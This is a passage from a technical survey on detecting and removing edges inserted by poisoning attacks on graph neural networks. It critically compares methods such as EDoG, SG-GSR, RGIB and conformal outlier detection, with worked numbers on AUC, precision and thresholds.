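5. Train a second generator in the same way, but without the filter.
6. Use a GNN to predict the class of every node, then run an outlier detector on the mix of classes around each edge.
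7. Average the scores. If the degrees of an edge's two ends add up to more than 6, the final score is the average of both generators and the outlier detector. Otherwise it is the average of the two generators.

The filter removes far more edges than the attacker could have added. With a 5% budget on Cora, the attacker inserts 271 edges and the filter removes 2,850, so at least 2,579 of those removed are genuine. They are missing only while the first generator trains, so the removal is less drastic than it sounds.

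The generators tend to be unstable, so Xu and colleagues train them for 15 passes through the data and average the scores from the last ten. The outlier detector is a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that most examples occupy and treats those outside it as abnormal. Its inputs also include betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. The detector only partly avoids the circularity, because the GNN that predicts the classes also trains on the suspect graph.

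The averaging rule is meant to reserve the outlier detector for high-degree nodes, but its threshold is low: a combined degree of 6 for the two ends of an edge. Nodes in Cora have about 4 edges on average, and the mean combined degree is at least 8. The outlier detector therefore influences the scores of many ordinary edges.

### How well EDoG finds inserted edges

Xu and colleagues tested EDoG on the real graphs Cora, Citeseer and Rule. Citeseer has 3,327 papers and 4,732 citations. Rule was a private graph from a large company. Its 719 nodes were rules from a transaction system, and its 3,375 edges connected rules that often fired together. The GNN's task on Rule was to identify temporary test rules.

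They used four attacks. The single-edge attack inserts one edge. The direct attack uses Nettack to insert edges at the target node, up to the target's degree. The indirect attack has the same budget but can't touch the target itself. The fourth was Metattack with a 5% budget. These are the average AUCs over the three graphs, from 2022, when the defender doesn't know the type of attack:

| Detector | Single-edge | Direct | Indirect | Metattack |
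|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older link predictor with five inputs | 0.599 | 0.429 | 0.350 | 0.476 |
| Katz index | 0.850 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.696 |
| EDoG | 0.861 | 0.755 | 0.829 | 0.728 |

The older predictor, the version of anomalous link discovery described earlier, falls below 0.5 on three of the four attacks, meaning that on average it scored the inserted edges as more plausible than the genuine ones. EDoG has the highest average against every attack, although its lead over the Katz index is only 0.011 for the single-edge attack.

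The abstract claims an AUC "above 0.8" against all four attacks, and the abstract of the 2023 conference version by Xu and colleagues repeats it. The averages for the direct attack and Metattack don't support that claim. The Metattack average also depends heavily on the private graph, as the results for each component show:

| AUC against Metattack | Cora | Citeseer | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link predictor alone | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
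| Generator without filter | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Generator with filter | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Outlier detector | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Full EDoG pipeline | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

On Citeseer, EDoG does barely better than chance and almost the same as a simple count of common neighbours, at 0.51. Excluding Rule, EDoG's average against Metattack would be about 0.61. Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to density. Rule has many more edges per node, which gives the detectors more information, while Citeseer is very sparse.

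On Cora, the link predictor alone does better than the whole pipeline, and using it as a filter raises the generator's AUC from 0.57 to 0.76. On Citeseer, it ranks most insertions above most genuine edges, so the filter tends to discard genuine edges and keep inserted ones, and the generator's AUC falls from 0.52 to 0.37. A defender can't tell from the suspect graph alone which case applies.

The direct attack shows the same trade-off between detectors. For targets in Cora with more than 15 edges, the link predictor reached an AUC of 0.32 and the outlier detector 0.91. For a single edge inserted at a low-degree node, the link predictor reached 0.90 and the outlier detector 0.29. The pipeline can't determine which detector is more reliable, so it averages them, which gives an AUC of 0.62 in the high-degree case. When Xu and colleagues chose the detector to suit the attack and the target's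 degree, the average AUC rose to about 0.85, but a real defender would rarely have that information.

The tests were also fairly small. Each real graph had 20 targets for the direct attack, 10 for the single-edge attack and 6 for the indirect attack, and Xu and colleagues kept only targets that the attack had caused the model to misclassify. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which ran more than 453,000 experiments, found that target selection and the training of the attacked model could completely distort comparisons between attacks. It also found that the usual selection underrepresents high-degree nodes. EDoG's tests do better on that point, since their direct-attack targets have between 1 and 32 edges. The benchmark measures how often attacks succeed, not how well a defender can find the inserted edges, so it is a reason for caution about the 2022 figures but does not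 update them.

Xu and colleagues also added between 1 and 16 random edges to Cora and Citeseer. They wanted EDoG to flag only malicious edges, which would mean a result near 50% on their measure for the random ones. On Cora the results were 10%, 52%, 35%, 31% and 17%, so in most cases EDoG scored the random edges as more suspicious than genuine ones. That may be an advantage for a defender who wants to remove every inserted edge.

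### Do the sampled subgraphs stay clean?

Sampling subgraphs is supposed to give the generator mostly clean training data. The argument rests on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose that a subgraph contains m of the graph's M edges and that every edge is equally likely to be among them. Each insertion then has a probability of m/M of being in the subgraph, so for b insertions:

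P(the subgraph contains an insertion) ≤ b · m / M

For one insertion in Cora and a subgraph of 30 edges, the bound is 30/5,430, or about 0.6%, which supports the argument well. With a 5% budget of 271 insertions, however, the bound is 271 × 30/5,700, or 1.43, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. If the insertions were scattered at random, only about 23% of 30-edge subgraphs would be clean.

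Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that, on average, more than 99% of subgraphs stayed clean in the single-edge attack and more than 90% in the multi-edge attacks and Metattack. For Metattack, this would require the insertions to be very concentrated. If there are 1.43 insertions per subgraph on average but fewer than 10% of subgraphs contain any, the affected subgraphs must average more than 14 insertions each, nearly half of their 30 edges.

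The subgraph size is an assumption here, but EDoG samples one subgraph for each node, which allows a check that doesn't depend on size. An inserted edge between u and v appears in the subgraphs of u, v and all their neighbours, because each of these nodes can reach both u and v in at most two steps. Cora has 2,708 nodes, so if more than 90% of the subgraphs are clean, at most 270 can contain an inserted edge. The endpoints of all 271 inserted edges, plus all the neighbours of those endpoints, would then have to total no more than 270 nodes.

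The insertions have 542 ends. Even if the neighbours added no further nodes, each affected node would need an average of at least two insertions. If each affected node also had four genuine neighbours that no other affected node shared, there could be only 54 affected nodes, with about ten insertions each. The true requirement for Cora probably lies between these two cases. For Rule, the insertions would have to be even more concentrated, with 168 of them within 71 nodes, or at least 4.7 per affected node before counting neighbours. Metattack may well concentrate its insertions on certain nodes, but a defender can rely on the 90% figure only after counting the affected nodes in each graph.

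The claim is much more plausible for direct attacks, where every inserted edge connects to the target node. If the target has four genuine and four inserted neighbours, and each inserted neighbour has four other neighbours, the attack affects about 25 of Cora's subgraphs, or 0.9%. With 20 genuine and 20 inserted neighbours, it affects about 121, or 4.5%.

Yet the unfiltered generator reached an AUC of only 0.46 on Cora when the target of a direct attack had more than 15 edges. This is probably because the inserted edges are concentrated in a few subgraphs, where they make one another look plausible to the generator however clean the rest of the training data is.

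### Holding edges out of training

A simpler way to keep an edge from raising its own score is to leave it out of training. The defender divides the edges into, say, ten folds, trains a predictor on nine of them and scores the edges in the tenth. Repeating this for each fold gives every edge a score from a model that never used it as a positive example. Masking an edge only during scoring isn't enough, because the model may already have memorised it during training.

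The other insertions are still a problem, because with 271 insertions and ten folds, an average of about 244 remain in the training data each time. Using fewer folds removes more of them, but also more genuine edges. A defender could instead hold out all the edges of one node together, which would stop insertions at that node from supporting one another. The predictor would then have to rely on the node's features alone, so this works only if they are informative and the attacker hasn't changed them.

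Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Bilateral Edge Noise for Robust Link Prediction*, explain why splitting doesn't clean the data. Link prediction normally divides the edges at random into an input graph, which carries messages between nodes, and a set of targets, which the model learns to predict. False edges end up in both parts. They call this bilateral edge noise, and they measured its effect on Cora by adding random false edges to the input graph, the targets or both. A graph convolutional network reached an AUC of 0.869 on clean data. This AUC is the probability of ranking a held-out edge above a non-edge, so it does not measure the detection of insertions. With noise, the network's results in 2023 were:

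| False edges added | Input graph only | Targets only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.803 | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| 40% | 0.786 | 0.805 | 0.742 |
| 60% | 0.749 | 0.806 | 0.697 |

At 20%, noise in both the input graph and the targets does no more harm than noise in the input graph alone, but at 40% and 60% it is clearly worse. When only the targets are noisy, tripling the false ones from 20% to 60% lowers performance by only 0.02. This fits the earlier calculation, in which insertions between unlike papers raised their own score without changing the ranking. On Cora at least, a defender who can protect only one part of the process should probably start with the edges that carry messages.

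### Learning from features or from trusted edges

If the attacker has changed only edges, the node features are not poisoned and can help judge which edges to trust. *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels* (2022) uses them to weight the link predictor's training examples. Its method, RS-GNN, gives an edge less weight as a positive example when the two nodes have dissimilar features. RS-GNN then drops existing edges with low predicted weights and adds edges between similar nodes.

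In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 edges between unlike papers were inserted. Giving each of the 1,000 edges a tenth of its normal weight would reduce their score from 0.20 to 100/4,100, or about 0.02. The 500 genuine edges would get the same lower score as the 500 inserted ones, so the weights don't help the predictor distinguish an unusual genuine edge from an attack.

*Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the predictor on a smaller set of edges that are probably clean. An ordinary link-prediction loss treats every observed edge as clean, so its positive examples may include inserted edges. The paper also shows that methods based mainly on features, including RS-GNN, do much worse when an attacker corrupts the features as well. Its method, SG-GSR, scores each edge by the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features and by the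 similarity of their node2vec vectors. Node2vec gives nodes similar vectors if they often appear close together on random walks through the graph. An edge enters the training set only if it ranks highly on both scores.

When In and colleagues kept 40% of the edges, about 95% of those they kept were clean. The discarded 60% also included many clean edges, and the final classifier was still far less accurate than one trained on a clean graph. A disproportionate share of the kept edges involved high-degree nodes, so the predictor had little training data for low-degree nodes. SG-GSR therefore adds edges to make up for the lost structure and trains separately on groups of nodes with different degrees.

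EDoG's filter is likely to have similar side effects, since it removes half of the edges before training. SG-GSR's feature test doesn't depend on the edges, but its node2vec vectors come from the poisoned graph. If an attacker inserts many edges in one place, random walks will cross them often, and the nodes at their ends will get similar vectors.

*Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) points out that most methods handle errors in only one of the features, edges or labels, and assume the other two are reliable. Its method, DA-GNN, instead models how errors in one can cause errors in another, and the paper reports better robustness in both node classification and link prediction. This approach is closer to a defender's situation when a fake account has both false details and false connections. However, a model of how noise spreads may not describe an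 attacker who chooses each change deliberately.

Trusted edges can also come from outside the graph. *Robust Learning on Noisy Graphs via Latent Space Constraints with External Knowledge* (2025) treats the noisy graph as part of a larger, better-studied one and uses the larger graph's cleaner links to constrain training. It tests this on a network of proteins and metabolites, where such reference data exist. For a citation graph, the equivalent would be a wider database that the attacker can't edit. This is probably the most direct way to avoid the circularity, but In and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a clean external graph is available, and a private graph like Rule may well not have one.

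### Discounting suspicious edges during training

EDoG's filter and SG-GSR's selection both run before the main model trains, so any mistakes they make carry over into training. The alternative is to look for anomalies during training. An early example is *Outlier Aware Network Embedding for Attributed Networks* (2018), which learns a vector for each node by reconstructing the graph's adjacency matrix. It also learns an outlier score between 0 and 1 for each node, and nodes with high scores have less influence on other nodes' vectors. The scores must add up to a fixed total, so the model can't give a high score to every node that is hard to fit.

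That method discounts nodes, so it would weaken an attacked node's genuine edges along with the inserted ones. Duan, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *AANE*, apply the idea to individual links. Their framework, anomaly aware network embedding, learns the node vectors and detects anomalous links at the same time. It has two versions, both built on a graph autoencoder, a GNN that learns by reconstructing the graph's edges:

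- AANE-H repeatedly selects the most anomalous links during training, using a heuristic rule, so that they do less damage to the vectors.
- AANE-D gives each node separate normal and anomalous vectors. The normal vectors account for ordinary links and the anomalous ones account for the rest, so a strange link needn't distort a node's normal vector.

In tests on six real networks, published by 2024, AANE detected anomalous links better than both ordinary embedding methods and methods for finding anomalous nodes. However, Duan and colleagues had generated the anomalous links with a heuristic, and none came from an attack designed to mislead a GNN. Also, if the model initially treats a group of inserted edges as genuine, AANE-H will flag genuine edges that conflict with them, and each further round will make the error worse.

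### Training that tolerates noise

Another approach is to leave the false edges in the data and make training less sensitive to them. Zhou and colleagues propose two such methods, both called RGIB (robust graph information bottleneck). RGIB-SSL makes two randomly altered copies of the graph and adds terms to the usual loss that favor similar representations of the same node pair in both copies and dissimilar representations of different pairs. A pattern that depends on a few false edges is less likely to survive the alterations. RGIB-REP uses the model's own scores to sample edges that look reliable, for both the input graph and the training targets.

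On Cora with 40% noise in both places, RGIB-SSL raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.855. Pruning edges by the Jaccard similarity of the features reached only 0.750, and a standard method for noisy labels reached 0.748. But RGIB-SSL also raised the AUC on clean data, from 0.869 to 0.926, so about half of its gain doesn't come from handling noise.

Zhou and colleagues also tested edges inserted by Nettack. With 20% insertions on Cora, the AUC was 0.797 with ordinary training, 0.830 with RGIB-SSL and 0.841 with RGIB-REP. At 60%, it was 0.701, 0.805 and 0.761 respectively. They describe Nettack's edges as more harmful than random ones, and their Cora results support this when the random edges affect only the input graph. On Citeseer the two differed little, with random edges doing slightly more damage at 20% and 40%. These budgets are much larger than the 5% or 10% usual in tests of defences. The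 AUCs measure how well a model predicts missing edges, and it is an open question whether the same training would improve the detection of inserted edges.

In *Characterizing Social Media Behavior under Limited Observability*, Wang and Wang (2026) measured the effect on a far larger graph, a retweet network of 1.56 million users and 1.11 million edges. They relabelled a share of the true edges as absent and the same share of sampled non-edges as present. They did this before dividing the data into an input graph and targets, so both contained errors. The test data stayed clean, with equal numbers of edges and non-edges.

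Wang and Wang measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds and would be about 0.5 for random guessing in this test. A graph convolutional network whose only input about each user was how much they retweeted or were retweeted scored 0.921 on clean data, 0.868 with 40% corruption and 0.802 with 50%. When they also gave each node a random but fixed identifier, the network scored 0.857 on clean data and 0.716 with only 5% corruption. The identifiers may have helped the model memorise individual false edges, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

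The corruption in this study was random, so a deliberate attack could harm the ranking more. Even random corruption shifted the scores long before the ranking deteriorated. With 5% corruption, average precision was still 0.926, but a threshold chosen on clean data accepted only 32% of the true edges. A defender who copied a threshold from a similar clean graph could therefore flag most of the true edges.

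## Deciding how many edges to flag

A link predictor ranks edges by how suspicious they are, but the defender still has to decide how many to flag. Even with a good ranking, many of the flagged edges can be genuine, because genuine edges far outnumber inserted ones.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers and 5,069 edges. A 5% attack adds 253 edges, for a total of 5,322. Suppose that a threshold catches 80% of the insertions and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine edges. The list then contains 202 insertions and 1,014 genuine edges, so its precision is about 17%. With b insertions, g genuine edges, a coverage of c and a false-alarm rate of f (the share of genuine edges that the threshold flags), the general formula is:

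precision = c·b / (c·b + f·g)

For 50% precision at the same coverage, the list can contain only 202 genuine edges, a false-alarm rate of about 4%.

The AUC hides this problem because it compares one random insertion with one random genuine edge, as if both were equally common. If the scores of the two kinds of edge follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC fixes the false-alarm rate at any given coverage. At 80% coverage, the results for this graph are:

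| AUC | False-alarm rate | Genuine edges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 49% | about 2,500 | 7.5% |
| 0.88 | 20% | 1,014 | 17% |
| 0.97 | 4% | 202 | 50% |

EDoG's average AUC against Metattack was 0.73. Targeted attacks are even harder to detect precisely because they can insert so few edges. If Nettack inserts four edges and the defender finds all of them with a false-alarm rate of 4%, the defender also flags 203 genuine edges, so precision is 2%. A precision of 50% would require a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

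### Measuring the quality of a list

Let A be the set of inserted edges, F the set of flagged edges and E the set of all edges in the poisoned graph. Zhu and colleagues use four measures, to which the table below adds precision, |F ∩ A| / |F|:

Effective sanitation ratio (ESR) = |F ∩ A| / |F ∪ A|

F1 = 2|F ∩ A| / (|F| + |A|)

Coverage = |F ∩ A| / |A|

Affordable sanitation budget = |F| / |E|

The ESR is the overlap measure from the GASOLINE comparison. The affordable sanitation budget is the share of edges that the defender can afford to deal with, since in practice a person often has to check each suspect. These are the values for three lists on the same graph:

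| List | Share flagged | Precision | Coverage | F1 | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% coverage, 20% false alarms | 23% | 17% | 80% | 28% | 16% |
| 80% coverage, 4% false alarms | 8% | 50% | 80% | 62% | 44% |
| Perfect ranking, 10% of edges flagged | 10% | 48% | 100% | 64% | 48% |

Zhu and colleagues report that F1 and the ESR show similar trends. F1 always rises with the ESR because F1 = 2·ESR / (1 + ESR), so their agreement is not independent evidence for either measure. Both also count every genuine edge equally, whether it is one of many within a group or the only bridge between two groups.

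The two 2022 removal experiments described in the first section test whether better lists of flagged edges lead to better classifiers. Zhu and colleagues removed only inserted edges, so precision stayed at 100% and their experiment isolates the benefit of coverage.

When they removed a mixture of inserted and genuine edges, they chose the edges at random, kept the number removed equal to the attacker's budget, and raised the share of inserted edges from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Because the number of removed edges is about the same as the number of inserted edges, precision, coverage and F1 all roughly equal this share, x, and the ESR is roughly x / (2 − x). If half of the removed edges are insertions, the ESR is only about 33%.

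Each step in this second experiment removes more insertions and also spares more genuine edges, so the experiment can't separate their contributions to the gain in accuracy. Its false alarms were also random edges, whereas a link predictor's false alarms are unusual ones. Removing unusual edges may reduce accuracy more if they are bridges, or less if they join papers from different classes and were already making the GNN less accurate.

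### Flagging a fixed share

The simplest rule is to flag a fixed share of the edges, starting with the lowest scores. Zhu and colleagues flag 10%. After a 5% attack on Cora, this rule flags 532 edges, but only 253 edges were inserted, so at least 279 of the flagged edges are genuine even if the ranking is perfect. After a 25% attack, the flagged edges can include only half of the insertions. The highest possible ESR is the smaller of the number of flagged edges and the number of insertions, divided by the larger.

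The table compares this limit with Zhu and colleagues' 2022 results on Cora. Their full system, FocusedCleaner, combines a link predictor with a search for edges whose removal improves classification.

| Size of Metattack | Highest possible ESR | FocusedCleaner | Link predictor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 29.2% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 91% | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| 15% | 77% | 49.0% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 43.6% | 14.5% |
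| 25% | 50% | 37.8% | 13.7% |

FocusedCleaner's low ESR after a 5% attack is partly due to the rule, which limits ESR to 48% at that attack size. The link predictor alone stays far below the limit at every attack size. If it also flagged 10% of the edges, an ESR of 12.5% means it found about 87 of the 253 insertions, with a precision of 16%. Random flagging would have a precision of about 5%, so the scores were informative, but about five in six flagged edges were genuine.

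The closest later figure covered here comes from In and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that about 95% of the edges they kept were clean. How good that is depends on the size of the attack, because a random selection of edges would be 95% clean after a 5% attack but only 80% clean after a 25% attack.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of edges that FocusedCleaner flagged. The ESR was highest when that share matched the size of the attack, which a defender rarely knows. Flagging more edges eventually raised coverage above 80% for every attack size, but with diminishing returns, especially for small attacks.

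The right share of edges to flag also depends on what the defender does with them. If a person checks each one, a precision of 17% means about six checks for every inserted edge found, which may be acceptable. Deleting the same edges automatically would remove a fifth of the genuine edges.

### Quantiles and balanced accuracy

A quantile rule flags everything beyond a chosen point in the distribution of scores. If the defender calculates the quantile from the graph under inspection, this is just another fixed share. FocusedCleaner has a version that flags nodes rather than edges, and by default it treats the most suspicious 40% of nodes as possible victims. Since there should be fewer victims as cleaning proceeds, the threshold changes at each step:

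new threshold = 0.3 × current quantile + 0.7 × previous threshold

If the quantile falls from 10 to 8, the threshold falls only to 9.4, so the rule flags fewer than 40% of the nodes. But if the scores then stop changing, the threshold approaches the quantile again, and the rule goes back to flagging 40% of the nodes even if the graph is clean. This does limited harm, because the flagged nodes only narrow the search for edges to remove.

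For their link predictor, Zhu and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes:

G-mean = √(accuracy on class 1 × accuracy on class 2)

The defender doesn't know which edges are insertions, so the two classes in the G-mean are presumably edges and non-edges. Choosing the threshold this way assumes that insertions look like random unconnected pairs, and it also flags many genuine edges that look like such pairs. In Dong and colleagues' 2022 tests on Cora, a GNN with masking reached an AUC of 0.92. If the scores are bell-shaped, the G-mean at that AUC is highest when the defender accepts 84% of edges and rejects 84% of non-edges. The defender would then flag the other 16% of genuine edges, about 810 of 5,069, whether or not anyone had attacked the graph.

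Labelled examples of insertions wouldn't solve the problem, because the G-mean gives both classes equal weight even when one is 20 times larger. For the predictor with an AUC of 0.88, the G-mean peaks at 0.80, where the predictor catches 80% of the insertions and wrongly flags 20% of the legitimate edges. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 4% catches 47% of the insertions. This lowers the G-mean to 0.67 but raises precision from 17% to 37% and F1 from 28% to 42%.

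### Choosing by validation accuracy

The defender can also try several thresholds, train a GNN on each cleaned graph, and keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on labelled validation nodes. This doesn't require an estimate of how many edges the attacker inserted, and it measures accuracy, which is what the defender ultimately cares about.

It requires correct validation labels, which the label-flipping attacks described earlier would corrupt. Even correct labels aren't always enough, because the attacker may have added edges to the validation nodes too. FocusedCleaner judges possible removals partly by the error on validation nodes. When Zhu and colleagues left apparent victim nodes out of this calculation, the ESR rose from 28.6% to 36.0% after a 5% attack and from 46.9% to 55.2% after a 10% attack. The calculation also used predicted labels for test nodes, so excluding validation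 nodes may account for only part of the gain.

Random variation is also a problem with small validation sets. Zhu and colleagues used 10% of the nodes, or about 248 on Cora. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two thresholds may be due to chance.

Validation accuracy is least useful against a targeted attack. Removing four inserted edges around one unlabelled paper barely affects the validation nodes, while removing 200 genuine edges may lower accuracy on those nodes. A defender relying on validation accuracy would then probably flag nothing and leave the attack in place.

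### Limiting false alarms

Conformal prediction calibrates a model's scores on held-out data, which lets the defender choose the false-alarm rate directly. *Anomalous Edge Detection in Edge Exchangeable Social Network Models* (Luo, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses it to test whether a new edge fits an existing network. The method randomly splits the existing edges into a training set, used to fit a model, and a calibration set, scored with that model. It then ranks the new edge's score among the calibration scores.

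Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a simple form of this comparison. With low scores as the suspicious ones, the p-value of a new edge is:

p = (1 + number of calibration edges that score no higher) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of calibration edges, and the rule flags the new edge if p ≤ α. For example, suppose 2 of 99 calibration edges score lower than the new edge and none ties with it. Then p is 3/100, and a rule with α = 4% flags the new edge.

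The probability of flagging a genuine new edge is at most α if the edge is exchangeable with the calibration edges, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds even for a poor model, although such a model will find few inserted edges. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may fail in networks that change as they grow.

The guarantee limits the false-alarm rate but not the share of false alarms in the list. With α = 5%, the rule can flag about 253 of Cora's genuine edges, as many as there are insertions, so half the list would be genuine even if the rule found every insertion. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false alarms, requires smaller p-values when fewer edges have low ones. Flagging only Nettack's four insertions while keeping that share at 10% requires p-values of at most 0.1 × 4/5,073, or about 0.00008. The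 smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the defender would need about 12,700 calibration edges, more than twice the number of edges in this graph.

In 2021, Luo and colleagues tested their detector on token swaps from the Ethereum blockchain, where it performed about as well as an older method. But 140 of the 307 test edges were anomalous, so a threshold that catches 80% of anomalous edges and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have a precision of 77% on that test set, compared with 17% on Cora after a 5% attack.

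#### When the calibration edges are poisoned

Luo and colleagues assume that the calibration edges are normal. Without an archived copy from before the attack, the defender has to take these edges from the suspect graph. If they are a random sample of that graph, about a fraction α of all edges will have p ≤ α, so the conformal rule will flag about that fraction whether or not there was an attack.

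Bashari and colleagues work out how contamination affects the false-alarm rate. Their bound is equivalent to:

false-alarm rate ≤ α − (b / (g + 1)) · (c − α)

Here b and g are the numbers of outliers and normal examples in the calibration set, and c is the expected share of those outliers that fall beyond the cut-off. If the detector catches outliers at a rate above α, the false-alarm rate stays below α, but the detector misses more outliers. With α = 4% and a clean calibration set, the predictor with an AUC of 0.88 has 47% coverage. Contaminating the calibration set with 5% insertions lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.3% and coverage to 38%.

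An attacker may instead choose insertions that look more plausible than genuine edges. The guarantee can then fail, but if c is 0 in this example, the bound rises only from 4% to 4.2%. More seriously, the rule would find almost none of the insertions.

Bashari and colleagues warn that trying to fix the calibration set by deleting its most suspicious edges also removes normal examples with unusual scores, so normal edges later look more suspicious than they should. In the example, removing the 253 lowest-scoring edges would raise the false-alarm rate from 4% to about 6%.

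They propose having a person check a limited number of the most suspicious examples, such as 50, and removing only the confirmed outliers. In their 2025 experiments on general outlier-detection data, this found more outliers while keeping the false-alarm rate within its target. On the poisoned Cora graph, about 35 of the 50 lowest-scoring edges would be insertions if the AUC were 0.88 and the scores were bell-shaped.

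*CRC-SGAD* (2025) applies a related method, conformal risk control, to detecting anomalous nodes. It relies on nodes labeled normal or anomalous, but a defender against poisoning would rarely have such labels for edges.

### Estimating the number of false edges

Peixoto (2018), in *Reconstructing networks with unknown and heterogeneous errors*, points out that the number of false edges is generally unknown. Even a link predictor with an AUC of 1 therefore needs the right threshold before it can recover the true network. He avoids setting one by hand by modelling the network and its errors together. In the basic version, the recorded graph misses each true edge with probability m and shows a false edge between each unconnected pair with probability q. If ω is the true probability of an edge between two groups of nodes, then:

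expected density between the groups = (1 − m − q)·ω + q

Since ω can't be negative, q can't exceed the lowest density between any two groups. Suppose a graph has two groups of 100 nodes, with 1,000 edges inside each group and 50 of the 10,000 possible edges between them. Then q is at most 0.005, so across the graph's 19,900 pairs of nodes, no more than about 100 of the 2,050 edges should be false. Peixoto notes that such limits are strict only for dense networks with few groups, but they show that a single graph can contain information about its own error rate.

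The full method samples many possible true networks and groupings, weighted by how well they explain the data. An edge's probability, π, is the share of sampled networks that contain it. Peixoto keeps edges with π above 1/2, which minimises the expected number of mistakes. If keeping an inserted edge does k times as much harm as deleting a genuine one, the cut-off becomes k/(1 + k), or 0.8 when k is 4.

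An error in the original karate club data shows how this works. The published table lists every pair of members twice, and for one pair the two entries disagree. A model that treats all pairs alike gives that edge a probability of 0.5. A model that includes the members' degrees gives 0.87, because one of the two members has many connections. Adding the group structure raises it to 0.93.

Peixoto also added random errors to a network of political blogs and a network of air routes. From a single noisy copy of the blog network, the method estimated the error rates closely. It did the same for the air routes as long as fewer than about half of the edges were missing. In most cases, the reconstructed network was closer to the original than the noisy copy was.

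On unaltered data, Peixoto's estimates imply about 32 false edges among the 16,714 in the blog network, where a 5% attack would add 836. For a network of American football games, they imply about 137 false edges out of 613. A record of games is unlikely to contain so many errors, so the model is probably counting real but irregular games as false edges. Peixoto raises the same possibility for missing edges in a worm's neural network, where the data may contain fewer errors than the method predicts but have too little structure to rule out the higher estimate.

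An attacker can also exploit the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere. If the example with two groups had a third group with no edges to the other two, the lowest density would be 0, so the limit on q would also be 0. All 50 edges between the first two groups would look genuine, even if an attacker had inserted every one of them. Peixoto extends the model to error rates that vary across the network, but applies this version to data with repeated measurements, which a defender rarely has.

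### Can a defender tell that a graph is clean?

No method can establish from the graph alone that nobody has attacked it. Peixoto shows that a single measurement can't fully distinguish a network with errors from an error-free network with different densities between its groups. An attacker can also produce a graph that could plausibly have arisen without an attack.

A trusted earlier copy of the graph makes it easier to detect large attacks. If a threshold flags 4% of edges in the old copy, it should flag about 213 of 5,322 edges in a new, clean graph. After a 5% attack, the predictor with an AUC of 0.88 would flag about 323. Chance variation would be around 20 edges if the scores were independent, so the defender could be fairly confident that something had changed, even though most of the flagged edges would be genuine. A harmless change, such as a new research field, could also raise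 the count. The defender wouldn't notice four insertions by Nettack, because they would add at most four flagged edges.

Checking edges against an outside source, such as the papers themselves, gives stronger evidence. If a person checks 300 random edges and finds no false ones, the defender can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the edges are false. In Cora, 1% is around 50 edges, so this result rules out a 5% graph-wide attack but not a targeted one. Checking the lowest-scoring edges instead is more likely to catch insertions that the link predictor scores low, but it will miss those that score well.

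## Removing, down-weighting or replacing the flagged edges

A defender with a list of flagged edges can respond in four main ways:

- Delete them all once, before training the GNN. This needs the least computation and works with any GNN. It suits accurate lists, because nothing later in the process restores a genuine edge deleted by mistake.
- Delete one or a few, score the remaining edges again, and repeat. This suits attacks that insert many edges at the same nodes, where the insertions make one another look plausible.
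- Keep the edges but give them less weight in the GNN's averages. This suits uncertain lists, since a wrongly flagged genuine edge still contributes something.
- Send them to a person. This suits short lists and edges that someone can check against an outside record. It also helps a defender who wants to find the attacker. Zhu and colleagues point out that an inserted edge in a recommendation system is an actual review, which can lead to the fake or compromised account behind it.

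A defender can combine these approaches, for example by giving an edge a low weight until someone has checked it. Some systems also add new edges that a link predictor scores highly.

### Deleting an edge or reducing its weight

In the first section's example, a node with the value 0 had three genuine neighbours with the value 1 and an inserted neighbour with the value −4. The model predicts class 1, the correct class, when the average is positive. If the fourth edge has weight w and everything else has weight 1, the average is:

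(0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 4w) / (4 + w)

Any weight below 0.75 makes this positive, so the defender doesn't have to delete the edge to correct the prediction.

The flagged edge could also be genuine. Suppose that another class 1 node with the value 0 has genuine neighbours with the values 0, 0, −0.4 and 4, and that the link predictor flags the last edge because it is unusual. The averages in the two cases are:

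| Response to the flagged edge | Flagged edge was inserted | Flagged edge was genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it (weight 1) | −0.20 | 0.72 |
| Reduce its weight to 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Delete it (weight 0) | 0.75 | −0.10 |

Deleting a flagged edge gives the best result if the flag is correct, but it gives the wrong class if the flag is incorrect. Keeping the edge with a weight of 0.2 gives the correct class in both cases.

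However, small weights add up. If the attacker connects the first node to four nodes instead of one, each with the value −4, and the defender gives each of these edges a weight of 0.2, the average is (3 − 3.2)/4.8, or −0.04, and the prediction is wrong again. Deleting all four edges would restore the average to 0.75. Down-weighting is therefore weakest against an attacker who concentrates many insertions on one target.

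### Why rescoring helps, and how it can go wrong

The one-layer encoder used earlier, with masking, shows what happens when the defender deletes edges one at a time. Its target starts with three genuine and three inserted edges:

| Edges at the target | Score of an inserted edge | Score of a genuine edge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 genuine, 3 inserted | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| After deleting 1 inserted edge | 0.35 | 0.55 |
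| After deleting 2 inserted edges | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| After deleting 1 genuine edge instead | 0.45 | 0.45 |
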